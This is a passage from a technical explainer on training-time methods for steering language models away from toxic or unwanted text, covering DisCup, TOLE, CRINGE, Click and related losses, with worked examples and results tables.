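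The replies also became less varied, with the number of different two-word sequences, relative to reply length, dropping from 0.40 to 0.26. Their perplexity under a larger version of BlenderBot rose from 5.23 to 7.93, which suggests less natural text. GeDi reduced toxicity slightly less than Director in the same test, to 18.7%, and its replies were even less varied, at 0.14.

Human raters found individual replies from Director and Click about equally fluent and relevant, although Click's replies had more variety and lower perplexity. When comparing the two, raters judged Click's reply more fluent 19% of the time and Director's 17%, and they judged each system's reply more relevant 21% of the time. But they compared single replies, so they could not see how similar Director's 25 replies to the same prompt were.

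## How do a classifier's scores choose the tokens to push down?

Director has to run its classifier head whenever it generates text. DisCup, by Zhang and Song, runs its classifier only during training. The classifier's scores determine which of the generator's most likely next tokens training makes more probable and which it makes less probable.

### From scores to weights

Training leaves the weights of the generator, GPT-2 Large, unchanged and adjusts only a control prompt, a series of about ten vectors that come before the text as if they were tokens. The vectors needn't correspond to real words. One control prompt steers toward positive text, another toward negative text and a third away from toxicity.

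Training goes through a collection of human-written texts. At every position in a text:

1. GPT-2 Large reads the prefix without the control prompt. Its k most probable next tokens become the candidates, with k set to 70 or 110 depending on the task.
2. The classifier reads the prefix with each candidate c added and gives a score d(c), its probability that this text has the wanted attribute.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights s(c) for raising the candidates' probabilities. A second softmax, with 1 - d(c) in place of d(c), gives the weights s'(c) for pushing them down:

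   s(c) = exp(d(c)/α) / (sum of exp(d/α) over all candidates)

4. GPT-2 Large reads the prefix again, this time with the control prompt in front, and gives each candidate a probability p(c). Training adjusts the control prompt to reduce the loss

   -sum of s(c) log p(c) - sum of s'(c) log(1 - p(c))

The first sum is the likelihood term. The second is the unlikelihood loss, spread over the candidates according to their weights. The temperature α controls how strongly the weights favor the most extreme scores.

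Zhang and Song illustrate the method with the prefix "The music sounds" and positive sentiment as the wanted attribute. The classifier scores "great" at 0.97, "funny" at 0.92, "that" at 0.50 and "boring" at 0.05. The table shows the resulting weights if these four words are the only candidates. Zhang and Song tried temperatures up to 0.1 and chose 0.005 for positive sentiment.

| Candidate | Score | Raise, α = 0.1 | Raise, α = 0.005 | Push down, α = 0.1 | Push down, α = 0.005 |
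|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.97 | 0.619 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| funny | 0.92 | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| that | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| boring | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

At a temperature of 0.1, "great" and "funny" share the weight for tokens to push up. At 0.005, scoring 0.05 higher multiplies a token's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, so "great" gets practically all of it.

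In the same example, the generator gives "great" a probability of 0.04, "funny" 0.07, "that" 0.11 and "boring" 0.10. At the lower temperature, the loss is -log(0.04), or 3.22, for "great" and -log(1 - 0.10), or 0.11, for "boring", so most of it comes from "great", the word that training should encourage.

The likelihood term also pushes down "boring", because raising "great" lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its probability. The likelihood and unlikelihood terms each contribute 0.10 to the slope of the loss on the logit of "boring", so adding the unlikelihood term doubles the push.

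"Funny" and "that" are pushed down too, with slopes of about 0.06 and 0.10, although the classifier scores "funny" almost as high as "great". In their appendix, Zhang and Song analyze a simplified loss with one good and one bad candidate. That loss also pushes down all the other tokens when the bad candidate's probability is below 0.5, but pushes them up when it is higher.

### Where DisCup departs from Bayes' rule

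Guided decoding multiplies the classifier's score by the generator's probability. For the four words above, the products are 0.039, 0.064, 0.055 and 0.005. Dividing by their sum gives "great" a probability of 0.24, "funny" 0.39, "that" 0.34 and "boring" 0.03. Bayes' rule nearly eliminates "boring" and leaves three likely words. "Funny" is the most likely because the generator gave it a higher probability than the other two.

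DisCup uses the generator's probabilities only to select the candidates, not to compute the weights. The likelihood term alone is lowest when the new probabilities equal the weights s(c), so at a temperature of 0.005 a generator that minimized this term would write "great" almost every time. The control prompt's ten vectors can't make the generator favor a specific word after every possible prefix, though, and the trained generator ends up with a general preference for positive words. The method probably works partly because the prompt is too small to fit its targets closely.

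The weights ignore how probable a candidate was, so only k, the number of candidates, limits how odd a favored word can be. Zhang and Song found that using more candidates improved control but worsened perplexity. A longer list is more likely to contain a suitable word, but also an unnatural one that the classifier scores highest.

### Only the differences between scores count

The weights for pushing down always add up to one. Suppose three candidates have scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 for being harmless. At a temperature of 0.01, which the researchers used for toxicity, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The third candidate gets two-thirds of the weight because the other two scored slightly higher, even though it is 97% likely to be harmless according to the classifier.

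Scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would produce the same weights. Adding a constant to every score multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. DisCup therefore can't distinguish a position where every candidate is fine from one where every candidate is terrible. When they are all terrible, training still makes the least bad one more probable, such as the mildest continuation of an insult.

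DisCup is therefore unaffected when a classifier overestimates the risk of every candidate by the same amount. But the spacing of the scores matters a great deal, because doubling the gaps between them has the same effect as halving the temperature.

When all the scores are equal, every candidate gets the same weight, and the likelihood term pulls the generator toward giving its 70 or 110 candidates equal probability. Bayes' rule would instead leave the generator's probabilities unchanged. Most prefixes in ordinary text have many harmless continuations and few toxic ones, so this flattening should be common in the toxicity task. It may be one reason the text became less natural as the number of candidates grew.

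The weights work best in the toxicity task. Suppose 100 of 110 candidates score 0.99 and ten insults score 0.2. Each harmless candidate gets a weight of 0.01 for raising, and each insult gets a weight of 0.1 for pushing down. Training therefore makes the insults less likely without concentrating probability on any single harmless word. In the experiments, the texts were more varied in this task than in the sentiment task. Zhang and Song give a similar explanation, that there are many more ways to be nontoxic than to be toxic.

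### The classifier learned from labeled texts, not prefixes

For sentiment, Zhang and Song fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on SST-5, a collection of sentences from movie reviews. For toxicity, they used about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million nontoxic online comments. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes any training on prefixes. Zhang and Song also distinguish their classifier from the one in FUDGE, which learns to predict how an unfinished text will end. DisCup's classifier apparently scores "The music sounds great" as if it were a complete review.

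Much of the resulting error should cancel. The unfinished sentence may make all the scores too low or too high, but every candidate follows the same prefix and only the differences between scores matter. The remaining errors depend on the candidate. For example, "The music sounds like" could continue with "a dream". A classifier that predicted the ending would score "like" somewhat higher for that reason, but one that scores only the words so far probably wouldn't, so DisCup favors words that express the sentiment immediately.

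Some published samples show this tendency. The trained generator, when prompted for negative text after "Toronto: Between the", continued with "bad weather and bad luck (or bad luck)". For toxicity, scoring only the words so far could help, because the classifier is less likely to penalize "complete" in "You are a complete" before "idiot" appears.

Small scoring errors matter more when no candidate expresses sentiment. If one neutral word scores 0.51 and another 0.50, the first gets 7.4 times the weight of the second at a temperature of 0.005. Random errors should mostly average out over thousands of prefixes, but the control prompt could learn a consistent error, such as a slightly lower score for "but" than for "and".

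There is some evidence that training on prefixes would not have helped much. In *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained the same generator with a related method and found that ordinary classifiers performed about as well as ones trained on prefixes, as in FUDGE. This result may not extend to contradictions, because their method uses the scores differently and they tested it on tasks in which a single word often reveals the answer.

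### What the unlikelihood term adds

In the sentiment tests, the generator continued openings from web pages by up to 20 tokens, and a separate classifier checked whether the continuations had the requested sentiment. The hardest cases were openings that GPT-2 tends to continue with the opposite sentiment. In the toxicity tests, all the openings were nontoxic, and an online service rated the continuations. The table includes ordinary prompt tuning, which trains a control prompt only to imitate texts that have the wanted attribute.

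| Method | Positive text after neutral openings | Positive text after negative openings | Perplexity | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt tuning | 78.08% | 40.88% | 38.23 | 0.108 | 27.40 |
| DisCup without unlikelihood | 91.58% | 49.92% | 44.20 | 0.066 | 39.84 |
| DisCup | 94.98% | 64.96% | 48.71 | 0.064 | 39.82 |
| Guided decoding | 96.92% | 56.04% | 228.76 | 0.062 | 354.78 |

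The unlikelihood term helped most when the opening had the opposite sentiment to the one requested. It raised the share of positive text after negative openings by 15 points, and the share of negative text after positive openings from 60.80% to 68.76%. After neutral openings, it added only about three points for either sentiment. On toxicity, the difference between 0.066 and 0.064 is too small to mean much.

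This pattern probably arises because the unlikelihood loss pushes a token down in proportion to its probability. The generator gives gloomy words a high probability after a gloomy opening, but insults are already rare after a nontoxic opening, so the loss has little effect on them. A test with openings that provoke toxicity would show whether the loss helps there too.

Most of DisCup's advantage over ordinary prompt tuning comes from using classifier-weighted candidates as targets instead of the next word of the training text. In the sentiment task, the training texts were movie reviews, so ordinary prompt tuning taught the model to write about movies as well as to be positive. A word such as "film" or "director" appeared in 69.60% of its positive continuations, compared with 3.24% of DisCup's. Given an opening about doctors who treat Medicaid patients, the prompt-tuned model described them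 as a group "not well represented elsewhere in the film". DisCup trained on the same reviews but ignored their sentiment labels and used the text only as prefixes, so its targets came from GPT-2's own candidates for the next word.

Human ratings showed the same pattern in a small test. Five people rated 80 texts from four systems, with 10 as the best score. DisCup scored 7.8 for matching the requested sentiment, compared with 5.8 for the guided system DExperts and 5.3 for ordinary prompt tuning. Their fluency scores were closer, at 6.9, 6.5 and 6.4 respectively.

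### Is training gentler on the text than guidance?

The guided-decoding row in the table is close to a direct comparison with DisCup. Zhang and Song used a FUDGE-style method to steer the same generator with the same kind of classifier, a GPT-2 Small trained on labeled texts. Guided decoding reached a toxicity of 0.062, slightly lower than DisCup's 0.064, but its perplexity was nearly nine times as high.

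Part of the gap comes from how many tokens each system sampled from. DisCup sampled from the 10 most probable tokens at each step, and the guided generator from the top 70. Sampling from more tokens raises perplexity with any method. For positive sentiment after neutral openings, DisCup's perplexity was 48.0 with 10 tokens, 76.6 with 30 and 92.5 with 50. With 70 it would probably exceed 100, which is still less than half of the guided generator's 228.76. The researchers did not report perplexity at different token counts for toxicity, so we can't tell how much of the larger gap there would remain if both systems sampled from the same number.

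GPT-2 Large computed the perplexities, so the measure favors text close to what that model would write unaided. This is a reasonable check for damage to the generator. Human raters could have provided a second opinion, but they did not see any text from the guided generator.

There are good reasons to expect a real difference between guided decoding and training. In guided decoding, each score directly affects the next token. If the classifier wrongly gives an odd word by far the best score, the system may write that word and then have to continue from it. In training, the same mistake contributes to one of many thousands of updates to the control prompt's ten vectors. The prompt mainly reflects what the updates have in common, so an isolated mistake has little effect. GPT-2 Large then computes all the probabilities itself, with the control prompt as part of the context, so it can choose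 words that suit both the sentiment and the sentence. Zhang and Song offer a similar explanation, that training the prompt together with the generator preserves more of the generator's original character.

This argument doesn't cover mistakes that the classifier makes consistently. Guidance and training both pass those on.

An independent comparison raises doubts about DisCup's fluency, but its control of sentiment held up well. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran twelve systems on the same four sets of openings and averaged the results of three classifiers. On the neutral openings from the original tests, DisCup produced the requested sentiment 92.18% of the time, compared with 94.31% in the original paper. Across all four sets, it ranked second of nine sentiment systems, with 91.5%.

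In Lorandi and Belz's reruns, DisCup's fluency was among the worst. Its perplexity was 117.5, higher than GeDi's 98.9, although in the original paper GeDi's was more than twice DisCup's. On a second measure, which corrects for rare words always being improbable, DisCup came eighth of the nine. Lorandi and Belz used only automatic measures, and some of their reruns may have gone wrong: DExperts scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, compared with 95.4% in its own paper. Still, their results mean it isn't well established that training produces more fluent text than guidance, at least for DisCup.

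DisCup has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 0.94 seconds to write 20 tokens, compared with 1.86 for GeDi and 2.54 for DExperts. The unmodified generator took 0.78. Like FUDGE and the classifier-guided method in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023), DisCup scores only the generator's most probable tokens, but it does so before generation. With 110 candidates at each position, a 20-token training text requires 2,200 classifications. About 1,000 training texts were enough for competitive results.

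### Rewarding the change in the score

The method of Li, Wei and colleagues, called TOLE, also trains a prompt for GPT-2 Large. The generator writes its own training texts, and each token earns a reward that depends on how much it changed the classifier's score:

reward = σ(score after the token - score before it)

where σ is the logistic function. Suppose the score of "The music sounds" is 0.60 (an invented figure). With the scores from the earlier example, "great" raises it by 0.37 and earns σ(0.37), or 0.59. "That" lowers it by 0.10 and earns 0.48, and "boring" lowers it by 0.55 and earns 0.37. Reinforcement learning then makes tokens with high rewards more probable at the expense of those with low ones.

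If every possible token leaves the score unchanged, each gets a reward of 0.5, and on average the rewards don't favor any of them. So TOLE, unlike DisCup, doesn't always push some tokens down. To reduce the effect of small errors in the scores, TOLE also sorts the rewards into bands and adds random noise within each band. The generator can then learn that "great" is better than "boring" but has difficulty learning a tiny preference for one neutral word over another.

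The drawback is that TOLE rewards only tokens the generator has written, while DisCup uses classifier scores for 70 or 110 candidates at every position.

TOLE produced positive text after negative openings 69.36% of the time, about four points more than the full version of DisCup (64.96%). The TOLE paper's table shows a 19-point lead because it lists DisCup's result without the unlikelihood term, 49.92%. TOLE also had much lower perplexity, averaging 17.05 over both sentiments compared with about 47 for the full DisCup.

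The researchers measured toxicity by counting how often at least one of 25 continuations of an opening was toxic. The rate was 10.5% with TOLE and 11.5% with DisCup, so the two controlled toxicity about equally well. On openings from a different source, TOLE's lead was much larger, at 8.0% to DisCup's 36.3%. However, DisCup's two toxicity figures for these openings are the same in the table as those for ordinary prompt tuning, which may be a copying error.

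### Training toward the guided probabilities

A more literal way to move guided decoding into training is to compute the probabilities that guidance would produce and train the generator to match them. Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*, do this with a scorer from NADO, the guided-decoding system that trains neighboring scores to agree. The target for each candidate token is

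q(c) ∝ p(c) × R(prefix with c added)

where p is the generator's current probability and R is the scorer's estimate that the finished text will be acceptable. The training loss adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the training text. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, multiplied by an adjustable weight.

If we treat the scores for "The music sounds" as such estimates and consider only the four candidates, the generator's probabilities are 0.13 for "great", 0.22 for "funny", 0.34 for "that" and 0.31 for "boring". The targets, from the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, are 0.24, 0.39, 0.34 and 0.03. The divergence is 0.52, and it is this large because "boring" has ten times its target probability. Reducing the divergence lowers the probability of "boring", raises those of "great" and "funny", and leaves that of "that" about the same. DisCup's weights, by contrast, would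 push down "funny" and "that" in favor of "great".

If all the candidates have the same score, the target equals the generator's current probabilities and the penalty is zero. Scores of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 barely change anything, while scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 make the first candidate three times as attractive as the last. This is sensible, but it means that adding a constant to the scores is no longer harmless, so calibration matters again. (Doubling all the scores would still change nothing.)

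Meng and colleagues also allow a lower target, such as 95% acceptable replies. If the generator already meets that target for a prompt, no penalty applies to that prompt.

The targets have to change with the generator, because both p and the chance of a good ending depend on it. In each round of training, the developers therefore sample new texts from the current generator, or reweight existing texts by how likely it is to write them. They then update the classifier on these texts, compute new targets and train the generator toward them. Without these updates, the classifier would keep penalizing "complete" for insults that the generator has mostly stopped writing.

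Running the steps one after another is slow, so the researchers ran them at the same time, with each step using the previous round's results. This made training three times as fast without loss of performance, but the scorer that guides training reflects the generator as it was two rounds earlier.

Meng and colleagues report that, in tests on data rich in toxic language, their method produced less toxic replies than any other they compared. The trained model also recognized toxic text about as well as one with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on toxic examples teaches a model to recognize toxicity but also makes it more likely to write it.

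## What if the classifier can judge only whole replies?

DisCup and TOLE both need scores for unfinished text, which are hard to check. CRINGE, a method by Adolphs and colleagues, needs a classifier only to label complete replies as good or bad. Training then treats every token of a bad reply as a negative example, including harmless ones. CRINGE still did as well as Director or better in most of its inventors' tests.

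### A contest between two tokens

CRINGE trains on good replies with the ordinary imitation loss. For each token of a bad reply, it does the following:

1. The generator reads the text before the token and gives every token in the vocabulary a logit.
2. The method takes the generator's five most probable tokens, leaving out the one that the bad reply contains.
3. It draws one of the five at random, in proportion to their probabilities, to serve as the positive alternative.
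4. It computes the loss

   log(1 + exp(s_neg - s_pos))

   where s_neg is the logit of the token in the bad reply and s_pos is the logit of the alternative.

The difference between two tokens' logits is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the loss equals log(1 + p_neg/p_pos). Suppose the bad reply is "You are a complete idiot", and after "complete" the generator gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6, "stranger" 0.3 and "mystery" 0.1. The method leaves out "idiot" and draws from the other two, so it picks "stranger" three times out of four. When it picks "stranger", the loss is log(1 + 0.6/0.3), or 1.10.

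The slope of the loss with respect to the logit of "idiot" is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.67. Training lowers that logit, raises the logit of "stranger" by the same amount, and leaves the logit of "mystery" unchanged. If one update moved the first two logits by 0.67 each, the probabilities would become 0.31 for "idiot", 0.59 for "stranger" and 0.10 for "mystery".

The unlikelihood loss would push "idiot" down with a slope of 0.6, which is nearly the same. The two losses differ much more when the probability is spread over many tokens. If an insult and the sampled alternative each have a probability of 0.05, the slope is 0.05 with the unlikelihood loss and 0.5 with CRINGE, because CRINGE compares the insult only with the sampled alternative instead of the whole vocabulary. This may be why CRINGE did better than unlikelihood training on safety and contradictions, though Adolphs and colleagues didn't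 test this.

However, CRINGE does not check whether the rival token is acceptable. If the generator's second choice after "complete" is "moron", CRINGE will often make "moron" more probable. Adolphs and colleagues describe the generator as an "approximate oracle" for good alternatives. They list this as a limitation because it assumes the generator is already good enough to offer reasonable ones. They saw improvements with generators of about 400 million and 3 billion parameters, but did not study in detail how the generator's quality affects the method.

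### Why harmless words survive

The CRINGE loss often pushes hardest on the wrong tokens in a toxic sentence. The table gives the slopes for three words from the comment about the bus timetable, using invented probabilities.

| Token | Its probability | Alternative's probability | Slope, unlikelihood | Slope, CRINGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| timetable (after "the bus") | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
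| are (after "that you") | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| idiot (after "a complete") | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Good replies also contain "timetable" and "are", which protects those words. Suppose the training data has 100 replies that begin "You are a complete", of which 80 are good and continue with "stranger", and 20 are bad and continue with "idiot". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that "complete" has only one alternative after "You are a" and that the two losses have equal weight.

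If p is the probability of "complete", the 80 good replies push its logit up with a total slope of 80(1 - p), and the 20 bad ones push it down with a total slope of 20p. These balance at p = 0.8. Without the bad replies, p would have gone to 1, so "complete" becomes less likely but remains a likely word. No good reply contains "idiot" at that point, so nothing pushes its logit up and its probability keeps falling toward zero.

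This protection depends on the weight α of the CRINGE loss and on the mix of replies. At a weight of 5, the highest that Adolphs and colleagues tried, "complete" would settle at 80/(80 + 5 × 20), or 0.44. A harmless word that appears mostly in bad replies would settle lower. With 20 good replies and 80 bad ones, it would settle at 0.2 even at equal weights. The names of groups that toxic comments often attack are likely examples.

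### Training on the generator's own replies

The loss alone needs no classifier, because the first round of training uses replies that people have already labeled. The classifier comes in afterwards:

1. The generator trains on the labeled replies until it stops improving.
2. It then writes new replies to the prompts in the original training data.
3. A classifier trained on the original labels reads each new reply in full and marks it good or bad.
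4. The new replies join the dataset, and training starts again.

People could do the marking instead of the classifier. Adolphs and colleagues ran at most two rounds of training, so the classifier labeled new replies only once.

Many of the bad replies in the first round's human-labeled dataset are ones the generator would hardly ever write, so training on them changes it little. The second round is meant to fix this by training on the generator's own bad replies, which are the kind it tends to write.

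But few unsafe replies are left by the time the second round begins. After one round, the classifier judged 94.5% of the generator's replies to toxic test prompts safe. If the rate was similar on the training prompts, 1,000 new replies would contain about 55 negative examples and 945 positive ones. The second round would then mostly train the generator to imitate its own approved replies. Adolphs and colleagues report no experiment that separates the two effects, so the second round's gains may come as much from imitating good replies as from making bad ones less likely.

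### Safety and contradiction scores

Adolphs and colleagues repeated the two dialogue tests from the Director paper with the same 400-million-parameter BlenderBot, toxic Wikipedia comments and grading classifiers. F1 again measures how many words a reply shares with a person's reply in ordinary conversation. The "separate token scores" row shows results for a generator that gives each token its own yes-or-no score instead of using a softmax.

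| Method | Safe replies | F1 | Replies without contradiction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 59.4% | 15.9 | 79.3% | 18.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| Separate token scores | 94.7% | 16.5 | 93.8% | 18.9 |
| Director | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

With one round each, CRINGE and Director are about equal. CRINGE has the practical advantage of changing only the training loss, so the finished generator needs no classifier head. It takes a clear lead on safety only after a second round, which none of the other methods got. Unlikelihood training and Director's classifier head could use the generator's newly labeled replies just as easily. The gap between 99.9% and 95.2% therefore comes from comparing two different training procedures, and it doesn't show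 that the CRINGE loss itself is better.

Director scores higher here than in its own paper, where Arora and colleagues reported 90.3% safe replies, or 93.3% with the regularizer. Its score on contradictions also rose, from 92.1% to 94.7%. The unmodified generator's safety score changed only slightly, from 60.7% to 59.4%. Adolphs and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they searched over several learning rates and loss weights, and better settings could be the reason. They copied the figures for FUDGE, PACER and the reranker from the Director paper, so those figures would not reflect any similar improvement. A five-point change between two runs of one method is larger than most of the gaps between the best methods in the table.

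The F1 scores suggest that CRINGE did not damage ordinary conversation. But they come from friendly prompts, and the safety scores come from toxic ones, so neither would show whether the generator answers every insult the same way. The published examples show some sign of this. CRINGE's replies to three different toxic comments all begin with "I'm sorry", and one then asks whether the user has any pets.

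### The same classifier labeled and graded

The same classifier labeled the generator's replies between the two rounds and graded the safety test. When it missed a toxic reply during training, that reply was added to the good examples and the generator learned to imitate it. When the trained generator wrote something similar in the test, the classifier probably missed it again. A score of 99.9% means that the generator's replies almost always pass this classifier, but some of the replies that pass may still be toxic.

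Adolphs and colleagues report no human ratings, which would have helped. In the Director experiments, people judged only 71% of the replies safe, far below the classifier's figure, so there is good reason to expect a gap between human and classifier ratings for CRINGE too.

They did check with a different grader, Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity. By its scores, 77.2% of the unmodified generator's replies on the test prompts were safe, compared with 93.8% for unlikelihood training, 97.5% for one round of CRINGE, 99.9% for two rounds and 100.0% for Director.

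Nearly all the toxicity was also gone when measured with a separately built scorer, which settles the most serious worry, that CRINGE had merely exploited flaws in one classifier. The second round also improved the results on both measures.

Director scored 0.1 points higher than CRINGE on the test prompts, but CRINGE scored higher on the validation prompts, 99.6% to 97.7%. Scores this close to 100% leave almost no room to tell good methods apart, so these results don't show that CRINGE is safer than Director.

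The two graders may also make some of the same mistakes, because both have been trained on Wikipedia comments. Jigsaw researchers helped create the collection of comments that supplied part of the classifier's training data. Perspective API rated 22.8% of the unmodified generator's replies unsafe, while the classifier rated 40.6% unsafe. Part of the difference could come from replies that endorse an insult without repeating it. The generator answered one obscene comment with "that's exactly what I was going to say", which contains no offensive word, so a scorer that reads only the reply would probably rate it safe.

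Researchers can repeat the check only until December 31, 2026, when Perspective API will shut down, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The API's operators have also retrained its model without notice over the years, so a repeat today might not give the same figures.

### A second round can hurt on new topics

Adolphs and colleagues also tried CRINGE on general conversation, where a reply can be bad for almost any reason, whereas toxicity and contradiction are fairly well-defined faults. They trained BlenderBot 2 on the set of about 22,000 rated conversations that Xu, Ung and colleagues had used to train Director. They again measured F1, this time against reference replies to the same prompts. One test set covered topics from the training data, and another covered new ones.

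| Method | F1, familiar topics | F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 alone | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Reranker | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Director | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 16.8 | 18.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 18.0 | 17.8 |

The second round raised F1 on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0 but lowered it on new ones from 18.4 to 17.8. The two versions tied at 17.8 when averaged over all the evaluation data. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the second round may have fitted the training topics too closely, but say this needs more analysis.

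The perplexity figures fit that suggestion. The generator became worse at predicting the reference replies, with perplexity rising from 9.6 to 11.6 on new topics but only from 9.3 to 10.1 on familiar ones. Wrong labels are another possible cause, since the classifier that Shi and colleagues trained on ratings of this kind made many mistakes.

All of these differences are small, and word overlap is a weak measure of reply quality. When one user asked for a good destination that not many people go to, the CRINGE model after two rounds recommended popular cities such as Rome, London and Venice, and called them "non-tourist destinations".

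Simple unlikelihood training scored highest on new topics by a small margin, which is some evidence against the idea that the contrast with an alternative token matters most. Its perplexity there was 9.0, also better than that of either CRINGE version.

### An outside test and a loss for whole replies

CRINGE did poorly when Zheng and colleagues tested it alongside Director on provocative conversations. With CRINGE, at least one of 25 replies was toxic for 43.7% of prompts, compared with 16.4% for Director. The rate was 45.3% with unlikelihood training and 45.0% for a generator trained only on safe replies. CRINGE's replies also had the highest perplexity of all the methods, 9.06.

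Several differences between the two tests could explain this. Zheng and colleagues tried weights of 0.1 to 0.3 for the CRINGE loss, while Adolphs and colleagues tried 0.5 to 5 in their safety experiment. Zheng and colleagues also seem to have trained only on the dataset's toxic replies, without a second round on the generator's own. Their measure is also much stricter. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.3% per reply would produce the 43.7%. Adolphs and colleagues graded replies from beam search, which avoids the unlikely words that random sampling sometimes picks. Still, Director did far better on the same measure, so strictness can't be the whole explanation.

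Click, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, also starts from a classifier that labels complete replies, but it doesn't copy the label onto the tokens. The generator writes 20 replies to each prompt, the classifier sorts them, and training pairs each bad reply with a good one. The loss for a pair is

max(0, γ + log P(bad reply) - log P(good reply))

where γ is the lead that the good reply should have. Zheng and colleagues set it to 20 for toxicity. If the bad reply has a log-probability of -30 and the good one has -34, the loss is 20 - 30 + 34, or 24. It reaches zero when the good reply leads by 20.

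This loss still pushes down every token of the bad reply, but the slope for each token is 1 - p. "Are", with a probability of 0.9, gets a push of only 0.1, and "idiot", with a probability of 0.1, gets 0.9. This is nearly the reverse of what CRINGE does. It helps when the offending word is less predictable than the grammatical words around it, but it also pushes down hard on unusual harmless words. If the two replies in a pair begin with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel exactly.

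Click pairs each bad reply with a good one that is slightly less probable, so that the two differ in toxicity more than in fluency. Toxicity was 8.4% with this rule, 10.5% with random pairs, and 20.0% when training always used the least probable good reply. A second round lowered toxicity from 8.4% to 5.6% but raised perplexity from 6.48 to 7.71.

Click's results have the same flaw as CRINGE's, because the classifier that labeled its training replies also measured its toxicity. That classifier was only 82.1% accurate on human-labeled test data. But Zheng and colleagues also collected human ratings, and the raters found Click's replies less toxic than those of the other methods.

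### Learning from users who may be wrong

Adolphs and colleagues assumed that the labels were honest. They warn that some users of a public chatbot will be "trolls" who give wrong feedback on purpose, and that a generator trained on human feedback picks up its users' biases.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, faced this problem with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to the public. About 30% of its users tried to trip it up or sent it toxic messages. Paid raters reviewed replies that users had disliked and judged many of them good: 38.4% of those marked off-topic, 45.8% of those marked inappropriate and 53.2% of those marked nonsensical. Weighting these figures by how often users gave each reason puts the share of good replies at almost half. Training with CRINGE on the unchecked dislikes would have lowered the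 probability of every token in the disliked replies, including the good ones.

Xu and colleagues instead trained a reward model on the paid raters' judgments and the users' feedback, and used its outputs as labels for the CRINGE loss. The resulting chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good replies 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. BlenderBot 3x was also trained on much new conversation data, so not all of the improvement is due to the loss.

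### From single labels to pairs

Most preference training today, including DPO, uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. A pair shows which reply is better even when both are good or both are bad, which a good-or-bad label on each reply can't show. In late 2023, some of CRINGE's inventors adapted its loss to pairs. Pairwise CRINGE treats the preferred reply as the positive example and the rejected one as the negative example, and a soft margin reduces the loss once the generator clearly favors the preferred reply.

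A simple soft margin multiplies the loss by σ(b - m), where m is the preferred reply's lead in log-probability and b is the target lead. With b at 2, the weight is 0.88 when the two replies are equally probable and 0.05 when the preferred one leads by 5. Pairs in which the preferred reply already has a large lead then have little influence. This matters when the loss acts on every token, because further training on such a pair would mostly suppress harmless words.

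On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions, Pairwise CRINGE did better than both PPO and DPO. Its inventors found that repeated rounds of training mattered, and that DPO could be extended to several rounds in the same way. Part of Pairwise CRINGE's advantage over ordinary DPO may therefore come from the extra rounds. The comparison also predates GRPO, so it doesn't show how Pairwise CRINGE would do against later reinforcement learning methods.

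DPO training can make both the preferred and the rejected reply less probable, because its loss depends on how much the gap between their log-probabilities has grown from the generator's starting point. If the preferred reply's log-probability falls from -20 to -22 and the rejected one's from -21 to -30, the gap grows from 1 to 8 and the loss falls. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) cites several analyses that found this decline in the preferred reply's probability. CRINGE should limit the decline because it keeps the ordinary imitation loss on good replies, which would rise by 2 in this example.

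The same work describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO lowers the probability of almost all replies and raises that of the reply the generator was already most likely to produce. CRINGE could have a mild version of this problem. It samples its alternatives from the generator's five most likely tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the token that was already most likely usually gains the most.

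## How is the offending token in a bad text found?

CRINGE pushes down every token of a bad reply and relies on good replies to protect the harmless ones. To push down only the tokens that made the reply bad, developers first have to find them. A classifier that can score partial text gives them three ways to do it:

- The onset is the first token at which the score crosses a threshold.
- The rise is the amount by which a token increases the score of the text before it.
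- Leave-one-out attribution deletes one token from the text and measures how far the score falls.

The table shows invented scores for the sentence "Your soup tastes like dishwater tonight" from a classifier that scores how insulting the words so far are. The empty text scores 0.02.

| Token | Score after it | Rise | Score of the sentence without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
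| soup | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| tastes | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| like | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| dishwater | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| tonight | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

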